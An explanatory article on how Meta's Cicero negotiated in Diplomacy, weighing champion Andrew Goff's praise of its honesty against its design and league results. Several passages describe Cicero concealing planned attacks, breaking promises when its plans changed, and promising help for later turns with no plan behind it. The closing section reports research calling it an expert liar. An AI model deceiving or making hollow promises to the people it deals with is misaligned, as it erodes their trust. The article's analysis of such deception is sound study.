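# Andrew Goff, Diplomacy world champion, on how Meta's Cicero negotiated

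## The game, the champion and the agent

Cicero is a computer program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then all move at once. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced it in November 2022, after it had scored more than double the human average in an online league. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, has praised Cicero's negotiating as patient, cooperative, empathetic and honest. The rules permit any lie and experienced players expect some, so the praise for honesty is surprising. Goff knows the game about as well as anyone, but he also worked on Cicero, so judging his praise takes some knowledge of the game and of what Cicero computed before it sent a message.

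### How Diplomacy works

The board is a map of Europe in 1901. Each player runs one of seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and commands its armies and fleets. Of the 75 regions on the map, 34 are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Each winter, a player with more centres than units may build new units, and a player with fewer must disband some, so capturing a neighbour's centre tends to strengthen the attacker and weaken the neighbour.

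*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules used in Cicero's games. On a normal turn every unit gets one order: stay put, move to an adjacent region, support another unit or, for a fleet, carry an army across water. All units are equally strong and there are no dice. Suppose a German army in Munich moves against a French army in Burgundy. With one army on each side, neither moves. If an Italian army in Marseilles supports the attack, the French army is outnumbered two to one and has to retreat or disband.

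A player acting alone therefore makes little progress. The seven powers start out roughly equal, so players need allies to gain an advantage, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study of Cicero. A player can order a unit to support another player's unit, and much of the talk in a game is about who will support whom, and where.

Players negotiate privately, one to one, before writing their orders. They may discuss anything, including whether other players can be trusted, and no agreement is binding. Alexander Miller, who helped manage the Cicero team, described the face-to-face tournament version in SuperDataScience's *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language* (2023). Players have 15 minutes to pair off and talk away from the board. They then write down their moves, which all take effect at once. Only then do they learn whether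 an ally has kept a promise or moved into centres they left open. Players call an attack on an ally, or any broken agreement, a stab. Cicero played online blitz games, which had five-minute negotiation turns and ended within about two hours.

Scoring also shapes the bargaining. An outright winner takes all the points, which gives the other players a reason to gang up on a leader. Most games end without an outright winner. Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908, and each survivor's share of the points was then proportional to the square of the number of centres it held, so ten centres were worth four times as much as five. With seven players, the average share is one seventh, or about 14%.

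### Goff and the other players on the team

Goff, an Australian, won the World Diplomacy Championship in 2009 in Columbus, in 2011 in Sydney and in 2018 in Washington. Goff also finished third in 2016 and second in 2019. At the 2009 and 2018 events, Goff won the North American title as well.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, a 2022 article in *Science* by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, is the main account of Cicero, and Goff is one of its 26 authors. Its contributions statement lists Goff, Karthik Konath and Markus Zijlstra for Diplomacy expertise and data annotation. It does not list Goff among the people who developed the algorithms or those who wrote the paper.

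According to the supplement, Diplomacy experts wrote model opening messages for Cicero to imitate in style. Annotators went through more than 3,000 messages from Cicero's games and marked each as sensible or not. Two expert players, both authors of the paper, rated messages in 126 positions that they had picked as interesting. Brown and colleagues do not name the people who did these tasks, but Goff, Konath and Zijlstra are the obvious candidates. Goff also appears with the researchers Noam Brown and Adam Lerer in the demonstration clips on Meta's gameplay page. So Goff studied Cicero's messages at length as a member of the project and helped improve them.

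Goff was not the only strong player involved. Zijlstra, known online as Captain Meme, played in an earlier Meta tournament that allowed no talking and made video commentaries on it, which Hood describes in *Zijlstra in Ridiculous Dip Game*. Konath later won the European championship in 2024. Miller entered the 2022 world championship but reports not placing highly. Brown, one of the lead researchers, won the world title in San Francisco and discusses the win with Kaner and Amby (2025) in *Interview with Noam Brown, WDC Champion 2025*. The players and the AI seem to have influenced each other, since another interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, has a segment on how AI improved Brown's play.

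### How Cicero chose a move

Programs that master chess or Go can learn by playing against themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the right kind of self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can beat on average. That guarantee no longer holds when players need allies, because a program that has played only against copies of itself may learn habits that no human partner shares. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen this happen in a version of Diplomacy without talking, where an agent that was superhuman against one opponent did poorly in games with several people.

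Cicero therefore learned from people first. Meta licensed data from 125,261 games on webDiplomacy.net, a free website for playing Diplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with a total of 12.9 million messages. The team took a language model that had already learned general English from internet text and trained it further on those messages. The model had 2.7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2022. The team also trained separate models on the same archive to predict moves.

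During play, Cicero repeatedly predicted what every player would do, refined the prediction by planning, chose the moves its next message should be about, generated several candidate messages and filtered out the bad ones. Meta (2022) gave much the same summary in its launch post.

The first prediction came from a model that took in the board, the recent moves and the conversation so far, and assigned a probability to each set of orders a human might give. The team calls this prediction the anchor policy. On its own, it is easily skewed by false messages. In one test position, the model gave about 94% probability to England shipping an army to Norway. Then Russia thanked England for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium instead. England had made no such agreement, but the model now gave the move to Belgium a probability of 85%. In human games, people write such thanks when there has been an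 agreement, and the model had learned to link the thanks to the move without learning that the agreement was the cause.

The remedy was a planning algorithm, piKL. It assumes that each player is after a high expected score but also tends to play as the anchor policy predicts. Formally, each player chooses the policy π (a probability for every available action) that maximises

expected score of π − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

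Here τ is the anchor policy and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The number λ sets the price of departing. The algorithm works in rounds. In each round it estimates what every action is worth against the other players' currently predicted policies, and computes

probability of an action ∝ anchor probability × exp(expected value / λ)

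Cicero averages the result into its running prediction and repeats the process, because a change in one player's likely moves affects which moves are good for the others.

To see the effect of λ, suppose a player has two possible moves. The anchor policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their expected values are 0.3 and 0.4, so the less usual move is better. With λ = 0.1, the two products are 0.8 × e³ ≈ 16.1 and 0.2 × e⁴ ≈ 10.9, and the usual move keeps about 60% of the probability. With λ = 0.03, the better move rises to about 88%. λ is the gain in expected score that multiplies a move's odds by e, or roughly 2.7. A large λ describes someone who follows habit, convention or what the conversation implied, while a small λ describes someone who chooses mostly by expected value.

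Because the sort of person Cicero was facing was unknown, it predicted the other players' moves using a λ drawn at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, with some rescaling for the position. It also ran the calculation separately for each of the six other players, using only its conversation with that player. If Italy and Austria have privately discussed a move to Venice, France cannot react to that discussion, so a prediction in which it does would be wrong. The expected values came from another model, which did learn by self-play, but without dialogue and with piKL keeping it close to human habits.

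Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the result with a position in which Cicero, as France, has proposed to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and pulls its own fleet back as agreed. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England agrees but also asks France to empty two valuable centres, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, since the full concession would leave it too exposed. During play, Cicero gave weight to what people wrote, but discounted it where they would gain more by acting otherwise. It had no lie detector for incoming messages.

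Days after the announcement, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote in Communications of the ACM that human players presumably think about what England wants or what Germany would do if threatened, and that Cicero played without representing such thoughts directly. From outside, its play can still look like a grasp of other people's motives. Cicero's reasoning about dialogue was also limited to the current turn, and it had no model of how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

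For its own move Cicero picked the action with the highest value of

expected score + λ × log(anchor probability)

with λ at just 0.003. The anchor probability reflects the conversation, so this second term is what inclined Cicero to act in line with what it had told people. It is a weak inclination. In the invented example above, the usual move's advantage from being four times as probable comes to 0.004 points of expected score, against a gain of 0.1 from the other move. Even a move that the conversation made a thousand times less likely would lose only about 0.02. In effect, consistency with the dialogue decided between moves of nearly equal value and did little else.

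### How Cicero wrote a message

The planner decides what a message will be about by giving the language model an intent, which is a set of moves for Cicero and the player it is addressing. The language model then writes a message based on those moves. For example, if the intent has Italy supporting Cicero's move into Bulgaria, the model might write a request for that support.

The language model had to learn which messages go with which moves, but the archive does not record what players intended. The moves they made are a poor guide, since people lie and change their minds. So the team trained a separate model to infer the moves that a message implied. To keep deception out of that model's training data, they estimated how likely each turn was to be followed on the next by an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn", and discarded the 5% of turns that looked most deceitful. They also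 added an artificial exchange after each message, in which both sides confirmed their orders, so that the model would treat the message as agreed. On a test set of 194 hand-labelled messages, the inferred moves included the labelled ones 97% of the time, against 77% for a simpler method.

As a result, a lie in the archive was usually labeled with the move the liar claimed to be making, and the language model learned to write what a person professing a given plan would write. It could do this whether or not the plan was sincere, so if the planner had supplied a false plan, the model could have written a plausible lie to match.

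Cicero's honesty therefore depended most on which plan the planner supplied. For the current turn, the team conditioned messages on the move that Cicero then intended to play. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate", but they name two drawbacks. A truthful message can tell a victim where the attack is coming. Hostile plans also gave the language model unfamiliar input, because people who are about to attack seldom announce it.

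Cicero chose the recipient's half of the intent by a different rule. It considered moves that the recipient was reasonably likely to make and that a human might plausibly bring up at that point in the conversation, then proposed whichever was best for Cicero. Its suggestions could still help the recipient, because piKL treated moves that served the recipient well as likely.

Supplying intents improved the messages. The two expert annotators judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% of those from a version that saw the board but had no intents. The annotators did not know which version had written each message, but they were members of the team and had chosen the positions. Even with intents, they judged about one message in fourteen inconsistent with the plan before any filtering.

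Several filters then went to work on the candidates:

- Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, looked for nonsense. In the league games they rejected 53% of what the language model produced.
- A second filter dropped messages that made Cicero's planned move look less likely than before, as a message contradicting the plan would. In testing it caught 65% of such contradictions and threw out 24% of the sound messages too. The test contained only 20 contradictions, so the 65% is a rough figure.
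- A third estimated how each message would change the recipient's behaviour, and what that would do to Cicero's expected score. When eight candidates differed enough on this measure, the worst three went.
- Simpler rules removed insults, verbatim repeats, strings of very short messages and talk of things Cicero could know nothing about, such as time zones or previous games.

The second filter favours honest messages, but the third can block some of them. A message that truthfully reveals an attack will usually lower Cicero's expected score, because the victim can defend, so the third filter is meant to stop it. Brown and colleagues compare this to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play Rock. Cicero could therefore talk to a neighbour about something else while it prepared to invade. This conceals the attack without requiring a false statement, though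 the neighbour may not care much about the difference between concealment and lying.

If a lie is a statement about one's plans that is false when made, the team did a lot to prevent Cicero from lying but very little to prevent it from breaking promises. Cicero recomputed its intents every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest plan. A message could be true when Cicero sent it and false three minutes later, after another player made a better offer, and nothing in the design required Cicero to tell the first player.

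Cicero's messages about later turns were not even based on a plan. To save time, Cicero filled in the future part of an intent with a prediction of what a human would do, without using the planner. Meta's project page shows Cicero, playing Austria, urging Italy to attack Turkey. Italy is willing but says it will need help in 1902, the following year, and Cicero answers, "Of course, happy to do that!" Cicero had no planned move for 1902 when it made this promise.

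## The 2022 league on webDiplomacy.net

Meta tested Cicero against people in a blitz league on webDiplomacy.net. Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was a program. It sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play, an average of about 132 messages and a little under two hours per game.

### Scores and rankings

Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%. Each game's points were divided in proportion to the square of each player's centres, so scores were very uneven. If a game ends with the seven players on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares add up to 238. The leader then scores 100/238, or 42%, the player with eight centres scores 64/238, or 27%, and the player with three gets less than 4%. Cicero's average was close to the second-place score in this example.

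The scores in a game always add up to 100%, so Cicero's average fixes the average of its opponents. If Cicero takes 25.8%, the other six players have 74.2% to divide, which is 12.4% each. Cicero scored 2.1 times as much as its average opponent and 1.8 times an even share of 14.3%, but these are two descriptions of the same result. In general, a player whose average share is s scores

s ÷ [(1 − s) / 6] = 6s / (1 − s)

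times as much as the average opponent. The ratio reaches 2 when s is exactly 25%, so "more than double the human average" means that Cicero took slightly more than a quarter of the points.

Forty games is a fairly small sample for a game with such uneven scores. In 280 simulated games against six copies of a simpler program, Cicero averaged 32.0%, and Brown and colleagues give a margin of 1.7 points. If that margin is a standard error, and if scores against people vary about as much, the standard error over 40 games is √7 times as large, or about 4.5 points. Cicero's lead over an even share was 11.5 points, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it. But its true average against these opponents could plausibly have been from about 17% to 35%.

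The supplement also lists every player's average in the games with Cicero. Cicero came 10th of 83. Six of the nine people above it had played only once, and one good game is enough for a high average, so it makes sense to leave out people with one game. Cicero came fourth among the remaining 46 players, which is the "top 10%" in Meta's announcement. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second. The person in first place averaged 35.1% over 11 games, too few to tell whether they were stronger than Cicero or luckier.

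Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league, against 20 other participants. Participants could play up to six games each and were ranked by the average of their best three. This rule favours people who play often, since someone who plays six games can discard the three worst, and only six participants played five or more. Because the ranking counted only three of Cicero's games, the tournament win is weaker evidence than its average over all 40.

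### How strong the opponents were

Meta did not publish ratings for the 82 opponents, but readers can use the supplement's list to compare regular players with occasional ones. The averages below weight each person by the number of games they played.

| Players | Number | Games played, in total | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 1 | 40 | 25.8% |
| People with five or more games | 18 | 129 | 14.4% |
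| People with two to four games | 27 | 74 | 9.6% |
| People with one game | 37 | 37 | 10.7% |

The regulars did better than the others, and Cicero's lead over them was smaller but still large, so its result did not come only from beating newcomers. The regulars' results also varied, and seven of the 18 averaged less than 8%. Fourteen people scored nothing, 13 of them in their only game, although a zero can also mean that another player won outright.

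Cicero was well above average in a mixed online field. The paper fairly calls this "human-level" performance, but the league did not show that Cicero could beat champions. USC ICT's news story *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* says more cautiously that Cicero "can beat many humans". It also quotes Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind, who had worked on Diplomacy but not on Cicero, calling the results "spectacular".

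Opinions differed on how Cicero would do against the best players. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* predicts that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, who came fourth in the 2006 world championship, would beat it easily. A reader's comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog cites an expert player who ranked the bot among the top five in the world at gunboat, the version of Diplomacy without talking. Neither opinion is based on a match between Cicero and a champion under normal rules, and the second doesn't cover negotiation.

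Goff's documented involvement in Cicero's play is limited to the demonstration clips on Meta's gameplay page. The clips show Cicero negotiating with Lerer, but the page gives no scores. The sample conversations in the *Science* paper come from test games against its authors.

The fullest record of an expert playing Cicero is a video by Zijlstra, the team member known as Captain Meme. Zijlstra was a strong player, listed in the *International prize list of Diplomacy* among the runners-up at a 2021 invitational tournament. Marginal Revolution's *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022) remarks that Zijlstra hardly comments on the AI and treats the game as one against "6 other very good players". An anonymous viewer explains in the forum thread *Facebook AI attains human-level in Diplomacy* that all six were copies of Cicero. This viewer noticed about four nonsensical statements in the game. They thought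 Cicero communicated much less well than a top human but made up for it with strategy, tactics and multitasking. This impression is useful, but a single game against six copies of Cicero cannot show how one copy would do against human experts.

Other strong players may have faced Cicero since. A listener's comment on *Back in the bar*, an episode of the Diplomacy Games podcast, mentions a queue for games against it on webDiplomacy.

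### Negotiating in five minutes

A human player with six possible partners and a five-minute turn has 50 seconds for each, including the time needed to study the board and enter orders. Cicero could hold all six conversations at once because Meta gave each one its own machine and used another to keep the orders up to date. It could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds. One small drawback was that each machine interrupted its work only for messages from its own correspondent, so a message to France might not yet reflect what Germany had just written.

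For blitz games, Meta also shortened the pauses between messages, which made Cicero send about four times as many. In simulations against programs that imitated human players, this change raised its average score from 32.0% to 50.4%. Against copies of Cicero, it made almost no difference. Brown and colleagues explain that the imitators were easy to exploit because they had learned from human games that someone who sends many friendly messages usually acts in a friendly way. The simulation does not show that people are as easily fooled.

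Mowshowitz thinks something similar helped Cicero in the league. He argues in *On the Diplomacy AI* that human players often give away an attack by not writing to the victim, because turns are short and they spend the time on the people they need. Cicero could write to everyone, so its victims got no such warning. This advantage did not require lying, since a neighbour could take a steady flow of messages as a sign of goodwill even if every message was true.

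According to Mowshowitz, anonymity also helped Cicero. Human players may retaliate after a stab even when doing so loses them points, and the fear of retaliation discourages attacks. Cicero looked like a human, so it benefited from that fear, but it did not waste units on revenge. Opponents also could not learn its habits from one game to the next. Two people played 11 games each with Cicero, but players could not see usernames, so the two could not tell that they had met the same opponent before.

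Mowshowitz also thinks the fixed end in 1908 helped Cicero, because Cicero took the end date into account and people used to longer games might not have. This is less convincing. The reader who replied on his blog thought the early finish hurt Cicero, which was good at endgames, and pointed out that an earlier Meta agent had done well in a tournament without a fixed end date. Mowshowitz admits he has played only one tournament game.

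It is also unclear how much of Cicero's success came from talking at all, as *More Victories, Less Cooperation* points out. The league had no silent version of Cicero for comparison. The best evidence from the league itself is a count of how often Cicero and another player successfully coordinated a supported move:

- Cicero and its partners managed this 2.6 times per game.
- With the orders that Cicero would have given before any conversation that turn, the figure would have been 2.1.
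- The human players in the same games managed it 3.5 times.

Conversation made Cicero better at coordinating, but Cicero still coordinated less than the people it beat. Much of its lead probably came from choosing better moves.

### Why nobody identified Cicero

No player sent a message during the 40 games suggesting that they thought they were talking to a program. In a chat after one game, someone suspected that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but this did not lead other players to identify it. Others may still have had doubts, since a player who suspected a bot might have preferred to exploit it quietly.

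Cicero made mistakes that could have exposed it. In a test on 362 messages, its classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense, so some nonsense probably reached players. The supplement describes a game in which Cicero, as Austria, suggested that Italy move an army into Venice and soon objected to the move. When Italy, played by one of the paper's authors, pointed out the contradiction, Cicero replied that all was well.

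Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that such errors passed as human in the league because players were short of time and because people occasionally make similar ones. Someone who contradicts themselves in a blitz game may have confused two conversations. Players with more time can compare messages and ask for explanations, and Cicero had little control over the explanations it gave. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore suggest longer games as a harder test. The anonymous viewer of Zijlstra's video expected Cicero to do significantly worse with the usual 15-minute turns of live play.

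The players also had little reason to look for a bot. webDiplomacy told its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI agents. But zultar had earlier announced the bots, in *AI bots on webDiplomacy*, as substitutes for people in gunboat games, where nobody talks. The league's players had no notice that a program was in their game.

Meta deliberately did not tell the players that they were facing an AI. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they feared that players who knew about it would treat it differently. In an earlier experiment where players could not talk, several people said that they had tried to find the agent in order to attack it. Because Diplomacy depends on alliances, such targeting could ruin the measurement. After the experiments ended, the researchers told all participants that they had played against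 an AI, offered them ways to contact the team, and asked for consent before publishing their conversations.

The secrecy made the comparison with human players fairer, but it means that the 25.8% applies only to opponents who did not know about Cicero. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), a blog post from the day of the announcement, proposes repeating the study with players warned in advance, to see whether good players could find weaknesses or would ally against the program. One poster in the forum thread guessed that Cicero would keep acting on the same promise from a player who repeatedly broke it. League players could not deliberately test this because they did not know which opponent to try it on.

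## What Goff said about Cicero's negotiating

Goff made most of these remarks in the weeks after Cicero's launch on 22 November 2022. Goff was a co-author of the *Science* paper and made some of the remarks in Meta's own videos, so they are not an independent assessment. But Goff could compare Cicero's messages with the plans behind them, which no opponent could do.

### The statements and their sources

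*Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a forum post from launch day, quotes Goff twice. In one quotation, he is most impressed by Cicero's ability to "communicate with empathy and build rapport" while pursuing its strategic aims. In the other, he calls Cicero ruthless, resilient and patient, and its dialogue direct but "surprisingly human". The post adds that, in Goff's view, Cicero became more honest over time, as strong human players do.

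The video captions on Meta's gameplay page describe Goff discussing similar topics. In one clip, Goff and Brown discuss how "patience, focus and empathy" make Cicero an exceptional player. In another, Goff and Lerer discuss its honesty as a tactic. Meta wrote the captions, so they show what Goff talked about but not his exact words.

Goff's remark about revenge is harder to trace. Goff said that many human players soften their approach or start to act out of revenge, and that Cicero never does. Goff added that Cicero is "ruthless in executing its strategy", but not in a way that annoys or frustrates other players. The earliest known publication is Pradeep (2022), *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans*, which appeared the morning after the launch. Pradeep credits "a blog post", but the remark is not in the text of the launch post by Meta AI (2022) or in the company's newsroom notice,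 Meta's *CICERO* (2022). It sounds like speech, so Goff may have said it in one of the launch videos. ForkLog has a reworded version, credited to "Andrew Groff", that someone seems to have translated from English and back.

On 8 December 2022, the team answered questions on Reddit through the account MetaAI_Official, usually adding the writer's initials. Goff wrote that Cicero doesn't get "tilted", a poker term for playing badly out of frustration, and that it lied only by accident. He said the team had discussed how to handle the chat after games, but every solution felt like "faking it". They chose the most honest approach they could, he said, although the players did not yet know they had faced a program.

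Goff gave his fullest account of Cicero's honesty in 2023, in a comment and an email for the Vice article *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*.

### Revenge and ruthlessness

Cicero's design supports most of what Goff said about revenge. Its planner looked for the move with the best expected score, so an earlier attack mattered only if it affected which move that was. In one of the dialogues Meta published, Cicero, playing Germany, makes peace with France after a war between them. Cicero asks for Munich back and for Holland to be safe. France wants Liverpool and a promise that Cicero will not attack London. Cicero accepts these terms, which a player with a grudge might have refused.

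Cicero also had a short memory. Emily Dinan, one of the lead researchers, explained on Reddit that its models were typically given only a few turns' worth of dialogue. They therefore lost access to old insults and favours.

But "never" is too strong. In another MetaAI_Official answer, Brown wrote that when all of Cicero's moves had the same expected value, such as when it was bound to lose, it tried to play as a human would. That could include retaliating against whoever had attacked it.

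Cicero's weak preference for human-like moves, set by λ = 0.003, can lead it to retaliate even when another move has a slightly better expected score. If people in its position would be ten times as likely to strike back as to play the best-scoring move, striking back gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1. Cicero would then retaliate if doing so lowered its expected score by less than 0.7% of the game's points. That is a small amount, but a player close to elimination may have an expected score not much higher than that.

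Brown also pointed out that programs trained only by self-play failed to predict that people would retaliate. Training on human games helped Cicero predict retaliation, though it rarely retaliated itself.

Cicero's design also plausibly explains its patience and resilience. The planner valued positions by the expected final score, so it could choose a quiet move over an immediate gain, and a betrayal could not discourage it.

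Goff's claim that Cicero's ruthlessness did not annoy people is harder to check. According to Vice, an early version trained on games without talking was so ruthless that people found it hard to work with, so the team had reason to watch for this problem. Goff mentioned personal feedback that people had enjoyed the league, but they may have enjoyed it without enjoying playing with Cicero. Meta AI went further in a post, writing that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants", but gave no figures for this. In the league, Cicero coordinated supported moves less often than the human players did.

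### Empathy and rapport

Cicero's messages could sound considerate. In one example from the launch, Cicero is playing Italy, and France says it is nervous about Cicero's fleets. Cicero replies that it understands, has no reason to attack and is going after Turkey.

Much of this tone came from human players, whose messages the language model had learned to imitate. To steer it towards imitating good players, Brown and colleagues rated each sender in the training data from one to five, and set the rating to five, roughly the top 20%, when Cicero played. The experts' sample opening messages also set a friendly tone. In one, Austria tells Germany that it always likes to see Germany doing well and offers to help. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, participants preferred the ones written with these examples 73% of the time. Some of the warmth Goff praised therefore came from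 experts' writing, possibly including his own.

Cicero's plans did not specify a tone. Bakhtin and colleagues considered adding tone to the intents but were wary of richer intents, which are harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose. The planner estimated what other players stood to gain, which helped Cicero make proposals they would like. Modelling people's interests in this way can produce considerate behaviour without any model of their feelings.

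Meta AI's launch post describes a more sophisticated negotiator, one that can work out that it will need a certain player's support later in the game and then devise a strategy to win that player's favour. But according to the *Science* paper, Cicero's reasoning about dialogue stopped at the current turn. The paper is the better guide because its account is more detailed and fits the rest of the design.

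The paper presents two sample dialogues with its own authors as successes, and they show what Cicero's rapport consisted of.

In the first exchange, Cicero, as Austria, promises Italy help in 1902 without a plan for that year. Italy asks whether to attack Turkey or head west. Cicero says that either could work but recommends a "lepanto", in which Italy ships an army into Turkish territory. It explains that the attack would be very strong because Turkey has committed itself against Russia. The advice is friendly and sensible, and it also suits Austria. According to Meta's commentary, the plan commits Italy to the partnership and should make it less tempted to attack Austria. The exchange fits Goff's description of rapport tied to strategic objectives.

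The second dialogue is much blunter. Cicero, playing France, offers to work with Turkey but insists on Tunis, a supply centre that Turkey also wants. Turkey refuses. Cicero repeats that it needs Tunis and says Turkey can take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey calls these impossible targets, Cicero lists two fleet moves, from Greece to the Ionian Sea and from the Ionian to the Tyrrhenian Sea, that would let Turkey take Rome in the autumn. Turkey admits Cicero is right.

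This wording shows little empathy. Cicero changed Turkey's mind by finding a better plan for Turkey, and Goff's word "direct" describes the exchange better than "empathy" does.

In another example from Meta, Cicero is friendly in tone but cautious. Italy offers to support an Austrian move into the Aegean Sea, and Cicero asks Italy to go to the Eastern Mediterranean instead. According to Meta, this commits Italy more deeply to the alliance and leaves Austria less exposed to Italian units.

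### How experts rated the messages

The most systematic evidence on message quality comes from the two expert players who rated messages in 126 positions. They compared Cicero's language model with two simpler versions, one that saw only the conversation and one that also saw the board but had no intents. Bakhtin and colleagues report these results, all from before filtering:

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably good |
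|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intents (Cicero) | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Giving the model the board state did the most to prevent mistakes about the position, and adding intents then brought its messages closer to the plan. The evidence that intents made messages better overall is weaker. The raters judged 47 of Cicero's 126 messages notably good, compared with 37 for the version without intents, and a difference of ten could be due to chance.

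The ratings also do not show whether Cicero negotiated better than people. The raters judged quality against what they would expect from an average human, but they did not rate any human messages. They rated single messages, not whole negotiations, and were not asked about empathy or patience.

Other experts were less impressed by Cicero's talk than by its moves. One of the paper's authors, who had come third in that year's North American championship, replied to a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who had watched a sample game and called Cicero's tactics mediocre and its strategy lousy. The author wrote that expert players generally considered both extremely strong, perhaps expert level, but saw room for improvement in the dialogue. The anonymous viewer of Zijlstra's video had reached much the same conclusion. This doesn't contradict Goff, who never said the dialogue was flawless, but it does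 suggest that his public remarks stressed the weaker half of Cicero's game.

Few of Cicero's league opponents could compare it with champions. One opponent, who claimed to be a poor player but to have done better than Cicero in two of three games, wrote in the MetaAI_Official thread that the field had a wide range of skill but no top players. They later added that some of the people involved in playtesting and design were "pretty good".

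Goff did not suggest that Cicero would do as well in slower games. When this came up in the MetaAI_Official discussion, Dinan said the team had originally aimed for games with 24-hour turns but could not have played enough of them. Messages in those games also tend to be longer. Goff added that a player who answered within five minutes at any hour "would not feel right at all". He thought turns of 15 to 30 minutes would be the most intense, because players need longer messages as well as quick tactical exchanges.

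### Honesty as a tactic

Goff told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie. He said that the language model had to overcome the many lies in its training data, and that Cicero learned, as the best human players do, that lying is a poor strategy. Miller wrote on Reddit that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys the trust they have built.

The argument is that a promise of peace is useful only if the other player believes it. Suppose that a neighbour attacks you on 30% of turns. If the neighbour promises peace every time, the promise tells you nothing and the risk of attack is still 30%. If the neighbour admits to four attacks in five and lies about the fifth, the risk after a promise of peace is

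0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70) ≈ 8%

If a neighbour never lies or changes plans, you run no risk by sending the units on your border elsewhere. So a player who admits to attacks is more believable when promising peace. Goff says he plays this way too.

Goff said that Cicero did better even if it openly announced an attack, and that the warning this gave the victim didn't matter. A victim who hears the attacker's exact moves may suspect a lie, then a double bluff, and so on, and ends up giving the information no weight.

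These two arguments partly conflict. If honest warnings teach a neighbour to trust Cicero's promises, they should also teach the neighbour to believe the next warning and defend accordingly. But a short game may not leave time for this. Cicero's games had at most 16 turns with negotiation, and because players were anonymous, Cicero could not carry a reputation from one game to the next.

Goff's claim about performance may well be right, but the *Science* paper gives no scores for a version that lied. Dinan said the team did not test a version without intents against people. The team also built a filter to keep Cicero from warning its victims. In a test on 127 situations, 62% of the time experts preferred the messages this filter accepted to those it rejected. So some messages were better left unsent, although the test did not measure who won.

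The researchers built honesty into Cicero, so it is also misleading to say that it "learned" to be honest. Its planner never compared lying with telling the truth. The team similarly built the filter that held back damaging messages, though Goff told Vice that Cicero learned on its own not to volunteer information. Goff, who said on Reddit that they were not an AI specialist, is a more reliable source on how Cicero behaved than on why it behaved that way.

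Goff's statement that Cicero lied only by accident is more accurate. He said that when Cicero sent messages "it meant them", and that it changed its plans later. This fits how Cicero was designed to negotiate about the current turn, although contradictory messages occasionally got past the filters. It fits promises about later turns less well, since Cicero had no plan behind them.

Brown acknowledged on Reddit that Cicero might also conceal its plans from a player it was about to attack. Pradeep quotes him as saying that deception "exists on a spectrum" and that the team filtered out the most extreme forms. According to Goff, Cicero would usually answer a specific question honestly, so an opponent who knew this could have asked about its plans.

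Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, made a broader version of this objection in The Conversation. He accepts that honesty is surprisingly effective in Diplomacy, but says this isn't true if your opponents know you will never betray them. Cicero's league opponents did not know this, and Walsh thinks anyone who did could easily take advantage.

Walsh overstates Cicero's loyalty by saying it always plays straight. An opponent who left a border open, trusting Cicero's promise, could still lose a centre if Cicero's plan changed. But the objection holds for what Cicero said about its current plans. An opponent could ask just before the deadline whether Cicero was about to attack and treat an evasive reply as a warning.

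Human champions who rarely lie are harder to exploit in this way. They can build trust over many turns and still lie on the one turn when it matters most, and their opponents know they might.

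## Later tests of Cicero's honesty and persuasion

Like Goff, others on the team called Cicero honest. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the lead researchers, went further on Twitter, saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", although "sometimes it changes its mind..." (quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*). MetaAI_Official also said on Reddit that Cicero didn't always do what it had discussed, but did not intentionally lie.

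Outside researchers have since checked these claims. One group searched the transcripts for deception, and another ran new games and compared what the players wrote with what they did.

### The charge of premeditated deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues concluded in *AI Deception* (2023) that Cicero had turned out to be "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. A program can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions of its own.

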